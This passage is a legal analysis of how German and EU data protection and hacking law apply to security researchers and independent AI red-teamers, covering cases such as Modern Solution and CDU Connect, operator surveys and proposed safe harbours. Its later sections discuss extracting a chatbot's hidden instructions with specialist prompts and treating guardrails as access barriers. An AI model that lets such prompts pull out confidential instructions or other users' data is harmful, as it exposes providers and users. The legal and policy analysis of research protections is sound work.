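Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for research, above all collecting as little personal data as the purpose requires and removing identifying details as early as it allows. In return, researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, store it for longer, and refuse erasure where it would seriously impair the study. Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act also limits people's rights to access and correct their data and to object to its use. It applies to private and federal bodies, while state universities follow similar provisions in their states' data protection acts.

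Health data are subject to Article 9, which prohibits their use unless a listed exception applies. According to Beckmann (2026), a lawyer who reports on German rulings, the Cologne regional court decided in September 2026 that Snapchat's chatbot "My AI" had violated this ban (33 O 120/24). A chatbot that encourages people to share personal information freely will regularly process sensitive data, even if the provider doesn't want them, and the provider cannot justify this on the basis of legitimate interests. The ruling concerns a provider, but Article 9 also applies to a tester who collects real patients' conversations.

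Section 27(1) contains an exception that lets researchers process sensitive data without consent if this is necessary for the research and their interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. The word "considerably" makes this stricter than the ordinary balancing test. The EU court held in 2023 that an exception under Article 9 does not replace a legal basis under Article 6 (C-667/21), so the team needs both. It needs neither for prompts about invented patients. If it wanted to compare the chatbot's answers to real patients' questions, it would do better to ask those patients for explicit consent.

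The website study could also fall under Article 9, for instance if it stored the member list of a self-help group. In Meta Platforms (C-252/21, 2023), the EU court said that one sensitive item brings a whole dataset under the article's ban on processing sensitive data if the items can't be separated when they are collected. This is a strong reason not to keep page text that the study has no use for.

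### Minimise, delete, secure, inform

The Chaos Computer Club's hacker ethic is close to the statutory duty to minimise personal data. Under the ethic, as Petersen and colleagues summarise it, hackers should limit their access to private data and not exploit what they find.

Deletion is harder for the chatbot team, because it needs complete records to defend its findings if the provider disputes them. A reasonable compromise is to replace names in the working copy and keep the originals in an encrypted archive with a fixed deletion date. If another user's conversation appears during testing, the team should keep it out of that archive, record when and how it appeared, tell the provider, and delete the text once the provider has what it needs to trace the fault.

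Storing personal data insecurely can be expensive. In a 2024 case about data that strangers had scraped from Facebook, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that mere loss of control over personal data can be compensable damage, and suggested around €100 (VI ZR 10/24). If a research server leaked 5,000 customer records, claims at that rate would total €500,000. The university would also have to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. German law largely exempts public bodies, including state universities, from data protection fines.

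Article 14 waives the duty to inform people individually where this would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. This exemption could apply to a scan of 20,000 websites, but the controller must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. A project page with a contact address and a way to opt out would do this. For their survey of website operators, Hantke and colleagues obtained approval from their institution's data protection officer and wrote only to generic webmaster addresses, which a data protection authority had found less invasive than contacting people individually.

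### Section 42 and the researcher's salary

Under section 42(1) of the Federal Data Protection Act, it is a crime to knowingly and commercially pass on the data of a large number of people without authorisation. Section 42(2), which matters more to testers, provides for up to two years' imprisonment or a fine for anyone who without authorisation processes personal data that are not publicly accessible, or obtains such data by deception, if they act for payment or intend to enrich or harm someone.

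Researchers worry about the words "for payment" because most of them receive a salary. The Criminal Code defines payment as anything of financial value given in return, which includes a salary, but the payment must be for the unlawful act. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice applied the predecessor of this offence to private detectives whose clients had paid them to track cars with GPS devices (1 StR 32/13). A university, by contrast, pays for research in general, and a researcher earns the same whether or not she sees any customer records. On this reading her salary does not meet the requirement, although a court could decide differently about someone hired specifically to collect leaked data. A reward for a particular set of records would be riskier still.

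The other elements give her more protection. Reading a public web page cannot be an offence under section 42, and processing with a valid legal basis is not unauthorised. The section is less clear about a customer list that anyone can open by typing the right address. A prosecutor would argue that its owner never offered it to the public.

Prosecution requires a formal request from the person affected, the controller or a supervisory authority, so a provider's promise not to make one would not rule out a case. Staff of state universities may fall under their state's data protection act instead, and many of these acts contain a similar offence.

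### A crawler, 100,000 letters and €170

Another case about money began with a scan much like the team's. *VI ZR 258/24* (2025), an order of the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice), describes a man who ran a crawler on his laptop to find websites using Google Fonts, a free collection of typefaces. By default, such a site makes each visitor's browser load the fonts from Google, which sends the visitor's IP address to the United States. A second program then visited the sites the crawler had found on the man's behalf, so that his own address went to Google. His lawyer sent more than 100,000 letters, each offering to drop the matter for €170, which would have brought in €17 million if everyone had paid.

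One operator paid, read about the scheme in the press and sued to get his money back. The local court in Hanover awarded him €70. The regional court awarded the full €170, holding that the man and his lawyer had intentionally harmed the operator in a way that offends good morals.

On 28 August 2025 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the appeal and referred three questions to the European Court of Justice (case C-654/25, according to PPC Land's *German court asks EU to clarify IP address data protection rules*). The German court asked when a dynamic IP address is personal data, whether someone can suffer damage from a violation they provoked only to claim compensation, and whether such a claim is abusive even if money was not the only motive. The last question matters because the regional court could not rule out that the man also wanted to alert operators to the problem.

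The Court of Justice of the EU had not yet ruled on the Google Fonts dispute by mid-November 2026. Heute's *Google Fonts* (2026) reported that an Advocate General, whose opinion does not bind the court, sees abuse where someone pursues a claim mainly for money. The court had already decided a similar dispute about a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter and demanded his data 13 days later. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), people cannot get compensation if their own conduct was the determining cause of the damage, and a company may refuse a request for data made only to set up a compensation claim.

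None of the three questions concerns whether the crawling was lawful. A university could run the same crawl, count the sites that send addresses to Google and inform their operators free of charge. The case therefore suggests that a scanner's motive affects what she may demand afterwards. Her motive also counts when interests are weighed under Article 6, but a good motive does not help her under section 202a. Researchers should keep any request for payment out of their reports to operators, even a modest offer to fix the problem for a fee.

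The question about internet addresses affects scanners more directly. The Bundesgerichtshof accepts that, for storage, it makes sense to ask whether the holder can identify the person. It suggests a stricter test for passing an address on, because the recipient may share it with someone who can. A week later, in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), the EU court confirmed that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. Maass and colleagues planned to release PrivacyScore's raw data to other researchers. Anyone releasing such data should first remove addresses that belong to private connections, even if they cannot identify the owners themselves.

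### The pending EU reform

The research rules had not changed by the end of November 2026. A year earlier the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the package would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research, which lawmakers might later borrow for copyright law. The Commission's draft definition includes research that also serves a commercial interest, which could help companies that test AI services.

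Science Europe, which represents research funders and institutions, argues in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* that the definition of research should depend on methods instead of expected usefulness, and should include exploratory and reproducibility research. This would help independent probing, because a second team that repeats the chatbot study a month later is doing reproducibility research.

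The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Commission's draft would let companies refuse data requests made for purposes other than data protection. This could hurt testers, because a data request is a simple way for a researcher to learn what a chatbot provider has stored about her.

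### Mostly a rule about method

Data protection law permits both of the team's projects if the team keeps little personal data and deletes it early. It forbids some things that testers do to make a finding look more serious, such as copying a whole customer database or keeping a stranger's chat. Otherwise, it mainly affects how the team tests, and it usually favours using invented people and the researchers' own accounts, as criminal law does.

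A legal safe harbour would have to include these conditions, because a German statute that exempted researchers from section 202a would leave the GDPR in force. The GDPR, unlike the hacking offences, also requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before starting a project that would still pose a high risk to people despite all precautions (Article 36). If the authority thinks the project would break the law, it must give written advice, normally within eight weeks.

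## German prosecutions and rulings against people who found security flaws

The best-known German case about a reported security flaw ended in a criminal conviction. Modern Solution, a company in Gladbeck, sold software that let small online shops offer their goods on large marketplaces such as Otto, Kaufland and Check24. In June 2021, a freelance programmer investigating a database error for one of its customers noticed that the software connected over the internet to a database on Modern Solution's servers. He used the password stored in the software to look inside the database.

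The database held the names, addresses, account details and other information of around 700,000 shoppers. Scherschel explains in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*, an article for the technology news site heise online, that Modern Solution stored the data of all its customers' shoppers in a single database and gave every customer the same password. The password was stored unencrypted in a program file that anyone could download at the time. The programmer said he had simply opened the file in a text editor and found the password next to connection details he already knew.

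The programmer told Modern Solution about the flaw, but the company was uncooperative, and he then went to a blogger who covered online retail. Modern Solution closed the flaw and reported both men to the police. It alleged that the programmer wanted to harm the company because he was developing a competing product. Prosecutors dropped the case against the blogger. In October 2021 the police searched the programmer's home and took all his work equipment.

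### From Jülich to Karlsruhe

In the first half of 2023, the local court in Jülich refused to try him, holding that he had committed no crime because the data was not effectively protected. The Cologne prosecutors appealed, and on 27 July 2023 the regional court in Aachen ordered a trial (60 Qs 16/23). It held that a password is enough to count as access security, and added that the data "could only be retrieved after decompilation". Decompiling takes some skill, so this would have answered the objection that the barrier was trivial.

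At the trial in January 2024, the prosecution spent much of its time trying to prove that the programmer had decompiled the software, but it failed. The traces of decompiling that the police had found on his computers all dated from after the alleged offence. Nobody at the trial opened the program file to check whether the password was readable, and the police do not seem to have done so either, although heise online had confirmed in June 2021 that it was.

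None of this affected the verdict. The judge said that parliament had obviously wanted to criminalise hacking as such when it tightened section 202a in 2007, and that a protection measure counted if it was "not easy for everyone" to get around. He therefore ruled that reading the raw program file and then connecting to the database was an offence. He fined the programmer, who had no previous convictions, €3,000 (17 Cs 55/23).

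The defence had argued that Modern Solution had itself given its customer the password, so the programmer, working for that customer, had seen only data intended for him. That argument might cover the customer's own orders, but hardly the data about shoppers of every other business in the database.

On 4 November 2024 the Aachen regional court dismissed his appeal (74 NBs 34/24). According to Scherschel's report on that hearing, *Modern Solution*, the judges did not care how he had obtained the password. It was enough that the password was neither easy to guess nor publicly known. They put more weight on his screenshots of customer data, which showed that he had seen the records and must have known they were not meant for him. They said he could have avoided liability by ending the access as soon as he realised what he was looking at.

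That remark is hard to reconcile with the rule that the mere possibility of access completes the offence. On a strict reading, he was guilty as soon as the database accepted the password. Intent probably explains the remark best. Someone who expects to find his client's data and finds a stranger's has not knowingly opened anything forbidden until he carries on and takes pictures. The Jülich judge drew the line earlier, at the connection itself, so a researcher would be unwise to rely on a grace period after connecting.

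The higher regional court in Cologne found no legal error on 3 July 2025. A second heise article, Scherschel's *Modern Solution* on the constitutional complaint, reports that the programmer then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the proceedings had been unfair and had restricted his freedom to practise his profession. On 15 September 2025 three of its judges unanimously declined to hear the complaint, without giving reasons.

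Accounts of the case differ, so the file numbers and dates are worth checking. Petersen and colleagues, for instance, put the conviction in 2021 and the Constitutional Court's decision in 2024, and name section 202c as the offence, but the Jülich file number dates from 2023 and the courts applied section 202a.

Four courts dealt with the case, but they produced less legal reasoning than that number suggests. The Aachen regional court settled the main point before the trial began, the Jülich judge relied on that decision, and the Aachen court then heard the appeal. The programmer's lawyer complained that the Cologne ruling had little substance. The Constitutional Court's refusal does not endorse the conviction, since the court can turn down a complaint without deciding whether the lower courts read the statute correctly. Scherschel takes the refusal as a sign that the court leans towards criminalising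 hackers of any kind, but an order without reasons is weak evidence of that.

His warning that publishing a flaw can be a fatal mistake in Germany also needs some qualification. Going public may well have provoked Modern Solution's complaint, but the courts convicted the programmer of gaining access, and the blogger, who had only published the flaw, never stood trial.

### The administrator at the health ministry

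The Federal Court of Justice never heard the Modern Solution case. Its guidance on weak barriers comes from BGH (2020), an order in case 5 StR 614/19. The defendant in that case was a system administrator at the Federal Ministry of Health, not a security researcher. He sold officials' emails to a pharmacists' lobbyist who ran a news site for the industry. Between the end of 2009 and November 2012 he copied mailboxes 33 times and handed them over on CDs, for €600 each at first and later €400. One of the last CDs held 2,378 emails.

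In 2009, the ministry removed the administrators' general access to personal mailboxes and set up a cumbersome procedure for cases where they needed it. When they complained, their chief showed them how to get around it by adding themselves, with a few clicks, to the list of people allowed to read a given mailbox. The defendant did this, copied the emails and then removed himself from the list.

The judges upheld his conviction under section 202a. The officials' passwords secured the mailboxes, even though they did not stop an administrator. A court has to ask whether the protection works against unauthorised people in general, not whether insiders or experts can get past it. A few mouse clicks can be enough to overcome the protection.

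The judges interpret parliament's requirement of more than negligible effort as referring to the typical case. A barrier counts if getting past it would normally take some effort, even if this particular offender needed almost none because of his knowledge or position. The judges exclude only trivial cases and barriers that anyone could get through without difficulty.

Difficulty therefore still matters to some extent, and Petersen and colleagues go slightly too far in reading the order as abandoning the question altogether. A defendant can still argue that the barrier would not have hindered an ordinary person, but he cannot argue that it was easy for him, which is the argument a security researcher would naturally make.

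The lobbyist fared better, at least for the time being, because the court set aside his conviction as a joint offender. It found that he had no influence on how the administrator got the emails and knew only that some trickery might be necessary. The court considered convicting him of instigation instead, and didn't only because he might have defended himself differently against that charge. A professor who asks a doctoral student to obtain protected records, and leaves the method to her, may therefore be at risk as well as the student.

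### Should weak protection count?

Many IT experts find the Modern Solution rulings incomprehensible. The statute covers only data that are "specially secured", and these experts consider a standard password stored in readable form inside a program to be a security hole. The Jülich court took much the same view when it first refused to try the case. Another objection is that the criminal law unfairly protects a company against the person who noticed the flaw, when the company neglected its own duties by leaving the data of 700,000 people behind one shared password.

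The reply is that section 202a protects the wish of the person entitled to the data to keep others out, provided that this wish is visible, however good or bad the security is. On this view, a password not only restricts access but also tells anyone who reaches the login that the owner wants only certain people to go further. According to the BGH order, how quickly or easily someone gets past the protection is irrelevant to this interest. A stricter test would also let every successful intruder cite his own success as evidence that the protection was ineffective, and courts would need an expert to grade the security before they could decide whether there had been a crime.

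This reply is convincing for ordinary passwords, even bad ones, but less so for a password that the owner has handed out. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages give login details already stored in the settings of a browser or system as an example of a barrier that does not qualify, because anyone using the computer gets straight in. Modern Solution's program was similar, since it contained the password and logged in by itself on every customer's machine. The prosecution's best answer is that the programmer took the password out and made his own connection, which Modern Solution had never offered to its customers, rather than just letting the program log in.

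Whether an ordinary person could have done the same is harder to decide than the judges acknowledged. Every computer has a text editor, but few people would think of opening a program file in one, and fewer would recognise a database password among the unreadable characters, which supports the conviction. But the exception for barriers that anyone can pass is meaningless unless it matters how easy the password was to see in the file. The Aachen appeal court treated this as irrelevant, and the Jülich court never examined it. The result may be right under the 2020 order, but the courts reached it without establishing how visible the password was, even though the only remaining defence depended on that.

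### CDU Connect

In the same summer of 2021, the security researcher Lilith Wittmann also faced a criminal complaint and a police investigation after reporting a flaw in CDU Connect, an app that Christian Democrat campaigners used for door-to-door canvassing. She had found that she could access tens of thousands of records. *Raus aus der Grauzone* (Rudl 2026), an article for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, describes her conduct as exemplary. She did not exploit the access, and she gave the party time to fix the flaw before it became public.

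The CDU apologised and withdrew its complaint against her after heavy public criticism, a few weeks before a federal election. In September the Berlin prosecutors closed the investigation, reportedly because the app's data had no protection against access and were therefore public.

Both researchers came across the personal data of many strangers, told those responsible, and waited until the flaw was fixed. The people in the two databases were about equally exposed. The difference in access security was that the programmer used a password and Wittmann did not need one. This matters because section 202a can apply to someone who gets past even very weak security, but not to someone who finds data with no security at all.

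This distinction has little to do with how responsibly someone behaves, which is one reason critics want to change the law. But testers can usually apply it on the spot, because they know whether they have just entered a login that nobody gave them.

This may not fully explain the different outcomes. An embarrassed political party had strong reasons to back down, and Modern Solution evidently did not. Wittmann also had a public reputation and many supporters, and the programmer had a commercial dispute with his accuser. But if the reported reason for closing her case is correct, the prosecutors would have had to drop it whatever the party did.

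### Investigations nobody hears about

Neither researcher had run a pure website scan or tested an AI service. The Google Fonts dispute began with a crawl, but the website operator sued to recover the €170 he had paid. PrivacyScore's team received a threat of a complaint under section 202a and has not reported any consequences.

People in Germany may have been investigated for a scan or for testing a chatbot without any public record of it. Prosecutors do not normally publish their reasons when they drop a case, and local courts publish only a small share of their judgments. Police statistics on offences under section 202a group researchers with data thieves. Someone who stops after receiving a lawyer's letter may never mention the letter.

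A researcher cannot judge from two famous cases how likely she is to be prosecuted, because journalists report the shocking cases and not those in which a company thanks the finder and fixes the flaw. Petersen and colleagues write that companies often accept such reports with thanks. The two cases still show that the danger is real, even for people who report what they find. The Modern Solution programmer had his house searched, lost his equipment and went through more than four years of proceedings, all of which may have hurt him more than the €3,000 fine.

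### A weak barrier in an AI service

Suppose the chatbot team notices that the provider's web page sends every visitor's browser a readable access key, which seems to open a database of stored conversations. Reading the page's code is no offence, because the provider sent it to the team. Using the key would be very close to what the programmer did in 2021, and German courts have already once rejected the defence that anyone could have found it. The team should report the key to the provider without trying it, even though the report will be less impressive and the provider may reply that the key opens nothing important.

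If the database instead responds to ordinary requests from anyone, without a key or login, the situation resembles the CDU Connect case. Section 202a then probably does not apply, but data protection law still does.

The ministry case is a useful comparison when a red team's account has too many rights. The account might show a menu that the provider meant only for its own staff. If every customer can see that menu, opening it does not overcome any access protection. If the team first has to change a setting to give its account extra permissions, it is doing much the same as the administrator did, even if the change takes only three clicks.

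AI guardrails are harder to classify. These rulings lower the standard for how strong a barrier has to be, but it must still secure stored data, which a filter that only blocks dangerous medical advice does not do.

The rulings matter much more where a guardrail protects stored data, such as the provider's hidden instructions or a customer's documents. It seemed doubtful whether an instruction telling the model to keep a text confidential is reliable enough to count as access security. After the Modern Solution case, a prosecutor could more easily argue that it is, because the instruction makes the owner's wish clear and the courts accepted as access security a password that was readable in a file.

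The defence would rely on the exception for barriers that anyone can pass. There is hardly a barrier if the model reveals the text to a customer who asks twice. But if it takes a prompt that only specialists know how to write, the 2020 order counts against the tester, because her expertise does not make the barrier weak. A prompt that once required skill but has since spread on social media falls between these cases, because anyone can now paste it in. The Aachen judges stressed that the database password was not publicly known, which suggests that publicity can matter, but a tester who relies on this cannot be sure how a court will describe such a new kind of barrier.

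Researchers take screenshots because companies often deny that a flaw exists, but in Aachen the screenshots were decisive in convicting the programmer. If a stranger's conversation appears in a model's answer, the team's script will already have saved it, which is different from deliberately collecting it. Running the prompt again to get a better example would look much more like what the programmer did.

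The ministry case also shows why a provider's consent to a test protects a tester better than its promise not to request a prosecution. The BGH did not decide in its order whether the formal request to prosecute the administrator was valid, because the prosecutors had at least implicitly declared a special public interest in the case by bringing the charges.

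## Interviews, surveys and requests for permission

Two prosecutions do not show what German lawyers generally think of scanning, how website operators feel about it, or how many researchers drop a project out of fear. Between January and May 2023, Hantke and colleagues interviewed nine legal experts, ten operators and five members of the ethics committees at two leading security conferences. Six of the legal experts worked at universities, and the other three were practitioners, including a prosecutor. There were 23 interviews, one of them with two participants. That summer, 119 operators also completed an online survey.

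### Five scans

The interviewers described five scans, each run by a fictional researcher. Operators who took the survey rated how comfortable they would be with the same scans. In the table, "comfortable" includes "somewhat comfortable", and the negative answers are combined in the same way.

| What the researcher does | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for a database flaw by making the database pause briefly | 70% | 23% |
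| Sends an invalid request that unexpectedly crashes the server | 55% | 38% |
| Changes a user number in a request and receives another user's data | 66% | 23% |
| Stores test code on a site, where it runs in visitors' browsers | 39% | 50% |
| Looks for confidential files left open to the public | 67% | 22% |

Most of the lawyers saw little risk in the database test, though several warned that a strict court could treat a deliberate pause as unlawful alteration of data. Only 38% of the operators were still comfortable if the researcher also read how the database was organised.

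The lawyers thought causing the crash could be a crime only if the researcher knew her request might bring the server down, although carelessness could lead to a civil claim. Most of the operators interviewed would forgive one crash but expected her to stop afterwards.

Six lawyers thought that a predictable user number is not access security, but added that other experts might disagree. The lawyers were much firmer that it is illegal for the researcher to change another user's data, even if nothing protects the data.

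They objected most strongly to the test code. All but one considered storing it on the site a criminal alteration of data. All but two also saw a data protection violation, because each visitor's browser reported back to the researcher, revealing its internet address. The files left open by mistake caused the least disagreement. One lawyer said that wanting a file to be secret is not enough without "some objective barrier to access". Six others leaned the same way, although they thought a random file name might count as a barrier.

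### Where lawyers and operators disagree

Like the lawyers, operators disliked the test code and tolerated the search for open files, but they judged crashes and altered data differently. 38% of operators were uncomfortable with an accidental crash, which is seldom a crime, presumably because they would have to repair the server. Changing a customer's data is a crime, but 28% were comfortable with it, and some of those interviewed said that every operator should be checking for such flaws anyway. Operators can more easily accept this because the data belong to someone else. An AI provider might similarly welcome a test for leaked conversations that its users would never have agreed to.

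The person who answers a survey may also have no say in how their company responds to an accident. Most operators regarded a criminal complaint as a last resort, but two said that after serious harm their company's legal team would require one, whatever the researcher had intended. A safety engineer at an AI company who supports independent red-teaming may likewise have no say in whether the company files a complaint.

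The ethics committee members all preferred that the researcher run the user number test between two accounts of her own. One member wondered whether this might breach the site's terms of service, and a legal expert agreed that it could, even if it was not a crime. None of the operators interviewed mentioned their terms. The chatbot team could face the same conflict, because testing between its own accounts best protects other users but may break a provider's rule against multiple accounts.

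Interviews of this kind bring out arguments, but they cannot show how common a view is in the profession, even when six out of nine lawyers share it. Expert statements can also go out of date quickly. The prosecutor said that no German criminal court had ever sentenced a well-meaning hacker, because prosecutors had closed all such cases before trial, but in January 2024 the Jülich court convicted the programmer in the Modern Solution case.

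### How much the 57% can show

Before the survey described the five scans, operators said how they felt about academic researchers running server-side scans in general. Hantke and colleagues report that 57% were positive, though the exact count, 69 out of 119, is 58%. About a third were negative and the rest were neutral.

The sample is too weak to show that most operators accept such scans. Most of the 200,000 invitations bounced, and the roughly 41,000 that arrived led to only 291 visits to the survey and 119 responses, a response rate of about 0.3%. Of those who answered, 92% had some security training, a share unlikely to hold for website operators in general. Even a random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true share of operators who accept scans could be just under half. Only 30% of respondents named Germany as the location of the largest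 organisation they worked for.

The differences between the scans are more reliable than the overall figure, because the same people judged all five. Operators who care about security may be unusually tolerant, but that does not explain why 67% of them accepted a search for open files and only 39% accepted the test code. The differences are also more useful for drafting a legal safe harbour, because they suggest that operators' acceptance depends heavily on whether a test affects their users.

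### Registering a scan in advance

Conference ethics committees see a study only after the researchers have finished it. In 2022 the committee of one leading conference examined 67 of 1,006 submitted papers and recommended rejecting two, but by then any damage had been done. Hantke and colleagues therefore propose that researchers register server-side scans with a trusted third party beforehand.

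The researchers would submit their question, method and expected results, and explain why a less risky method would not work. Ethics reviewers, ideally with legal advisers, would weigh the benefits against the possible harm and discuss changes with the team. Approved projects would receive time slots so that teams did not test the same servers at once. The third party would also publish a list of current scans with their internet addresses and contact details, so that operators who noticed strange traffic could find out who was behind it.

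Registration would provide evidence of the researchers' intent, which could help against a charge of computer sabotage, but it would not make a scan legal. One of the law professors pointed out that it would not prevent a civil lawsuit either. The academic lawyers all liked the idea, while the practitioners thought it would require substantial changes to the law.

People disagreed about who should run the scheme. Some of the lawyers suggested the Federal Office for Information Security. The ethics committee members did not want a national body to supervise worldwide scans, and the operators interviewed expected a government agency to cause delays. Operators in the survey rated, from one to five, how competent various bodies would be. Non-profit groups and organisations of well-meaning hackers averaged 4.15 and academic institutions 3.79, but government agencies averaged only 2.78, and industry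 bodies and international organisations 2.67 each.

With registration, the share of operators who were positive about scans rose from 58% to 73%, and the negative share fell from 33% to 13%. Most of the gain was in the "somewhat comfortable" group, while the share who were fully comfortable rose only from 36% to 38%. Some operators became less positive because they thought the scheme would delay researchers while criminals carried on scanning. The same people answered both questions in one sitting, after reading a description of the scheme by the team that invented it, so some of the increase may be politeness.

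Nobody has tested whether such a body could handle the work. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper said it ignored many obstacles and so misrepresented how feasible the scheme was. Hantke and colleagues call setting up the body "an enormous task". They cite medical research and the safety board of the Tor anonymity network as evidence that prior review can work.

### What registration would need for AI tests

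A register for AI tests could not copy the public list, because the provider should not know which account belongs to the chatbot study. The third party would have to keep the account details confidential until the study ended, or reveal them only if the provider suspended the account or threatened to sue.

The provider would also have to agree to the testing in advance. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies either let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide which research accounts to authorise, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. If a provider agreed to accept every test that such an organisation approved, a German court could treat the agreement as consent under section 202a. Registration alone would not provide that consent.

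Reviewers would need different expertise, because the main danger is often the model's answers rather than the load on a server. Doctors could judge the prompts about medicines, but not a test of whether a model helps people build weapons. A body covering both would need several panels and rules for storing dangerous results.

Quick approval would matter more than in web scanning. In the conference talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) points out that companies often change their models and safeguards after release. If a board took four months to approve a test, the chatbot might no longer exist by then. The board could avoid this by giving standing approval to low-risk methods, such as questions from invented patients, and reviewing only the riskier projects individually.

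HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, offers a standard statement for AI testing. Organisations that adopt it commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised. This general authorisation avoids the delay of individual review, but leaves open who resolves disputes about good faith. A registration body could decide whether a test was in good faith before it began.

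### Seventy-five requests for permission

Researchers would not need a register if companies readily gave permission when asked. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, tested whether they do. Four experienced security researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software sold in the United States, contacting each maker about one product. Two were well-known professors, and the other two worked independently, one in the United States and one in the EU.

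Each company received an email asking for permission to examine the product and, if necessary, bypass its security mechanisms. About half of the emails mentioned the American copyright statute that restricts bypassing such mechanisms. If a company did not reply, its legal department received a registered letter, unless the email had come from the American independent researcher, who chose not to send letters.

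Thirty-six of the 75 companies replied. Fifteen gave permission, five refused, and ten seemed willing to talk but never reached a decision. The research team ended the remaining six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted a phone call and the study allowed only written answers. Some companies replied the same day, but one approval took eight months.

Only two of the 15 companies that gave permission set no conditions. That is 13.3% of the 15, but less than 3% of all the companies asked. Petersen and colleagues mistakenly report the 13% as a share of all those asked, which makes unrestricted permission look five times as common as it was. Twelve of the 15 wanted advance notice of any findings, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a confidentiality agreement.

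The professors wrote to 38 companies and received 13 permissions, while the independent researchers wrote to 37 and received two. The paper compares 13 out of 33 with two out of 20, because it leaves out exchanges that the team ended and companies that did not reply and may never have received the request. The gap is large either way, and a statistical test suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning the copyright statute made no clear difference.

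The study probably makes companies look somewhat less cooperative than they are. A real researcher would have taken the phone calls, and some companies may have distrusted a vague request from a stranger. But even if all ten undecided companies and all six that the team dropped had agreed, only 31 of the 75 would have given permission. The study is also almost ten years old, and it covered products that a researcher could buy and take apart. A company that runs its product on its own servers has more reason to worry about tests and more power to stop them.

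These results count against making consent a condition of a legal safe harbour. Silence was the most common response, and under section 202a silence is not authorisation. The chatbot team has a university's support and only one company to write to, so it might do better than most. But it could still wait months and then receive permission on the condition that the provider approves the article. An independent tester would probably hear nothing. A rule could instead require researchers to notify the provider or an outside body. This would still identify the researchers without giving the provider a veto.

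Even asking can seem risky to researchers. Three other researchers agreed to take part in the study but withdrew before it began. Two feared retaliation from companies that they or their staff dealt with regularly, and some of their projects received company funding.

### Security researchers who hold back

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people on security mailing lists about fear of legal action. To avoid leading respondents, they listed legal concerns among four ordinary reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of computing equipment. Of the 110 people who completed the survey, 38% agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the others. But 40 of the 110 strongly disagreed with it, so the law seems to deter some researchers a great deal and others hardly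 at all.

About 22% of respondents had received a legal threat over their research, and two had been sued. One wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", meaning they had not reported a vulnerability they knew about. Only about 8% of the 1,369 people invited took part, and those who had faced legal trouble may have been more likely to answer.

*Under Pressure*, a newer survey, has similar problems. Doe and Whittaker (2026) recruited 90 security researchers and 22 journalists through their websites and social media. Of the 112 respondents, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, but this includes threats from criminals, so it does not measure fear of the law alone. About half had received a legal threat. The report also gives a figure of 69%, which seems to count only people who had received a threat of some kind. Of those who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or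 change their work.

Interviews give a better idea of what researchers do when they are afraid. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, as well as eight professionals who support researchers facing legal risks. A summary of the study, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), reports that people abandoned projects, avoided whole fields or kept vulnerabilities to themselves. According to *Above the Parapets*, an article by the advocacy group disclose.io, three of them were offered "life-changing money" for their silence and the unpublished flaws they had found.

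The researchers Park and Thomas interviewed named contract law more often than any hacking statute as a source of risk, because their work often involved breaking terms of service. The study is therefore especially relevant to independent probing, where those terms are usually the main obstacle. A reform limited to criminal law might leave much of the fear in place. But Park and Thomas deliberately chose people who had experienced legal risk, so their interviews cannot show how many researchers hold back because of it.

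Universities offered less protection than the permission study might suggest. Park and Thomas's participants had mixed experiences with their universities' lawyers, more often bad than good, and those who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. A professor's title may help persuade a company to answer an email, but it doesn't guarantee that the university will defend her if the company sues.

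The evidence for Germany consists mostly of impressions. Hantke (2024), in *Well, What Would You Say if I Said That You Could?*, describes how researchers and ethical hackers hesitate because the law is unclear. Petersen and colleagues held three workshops and several expert interviews in May and June 2026. They report that volunteers who fear prosecution often send their findings to the Federal Office for Information Security or the Chaos Computer Club instead of to the company concerned. These bodies then receive more reports than they can easily handle. Their white paper does not give the number of reports sent this way.

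### AI evaluators

The evidence on people who test AI services is anecdotal. No published survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to count how many of them have avoided or delayed a study for fear of legal action or losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues provide the most detailed account, but they base it on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues in the field. They write that many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, and that some choose harmless topics over more serious ones or share their results only with close contacts.

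In his talk, Longpre added that researchers without connections to the leading laboratories feared losing access to their accounts and hurting their chances of being hired by those laboratories. Website operators rarely have that kind of influence over the people who scan them. A legal safe harbour could not remove the worry about jobs, but a rule allowing anonymous testing through a university might reduce it.

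Later papers have not added any numbers. Gorijavolu and colleagues write that "no reliable permission pathway exists" for testing consumer health chatbots. They compare evaluators with security researchers before companies began promising not to sue them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still cites Longpre and colleagues on researchers' fear of losing access or facing legal threats.

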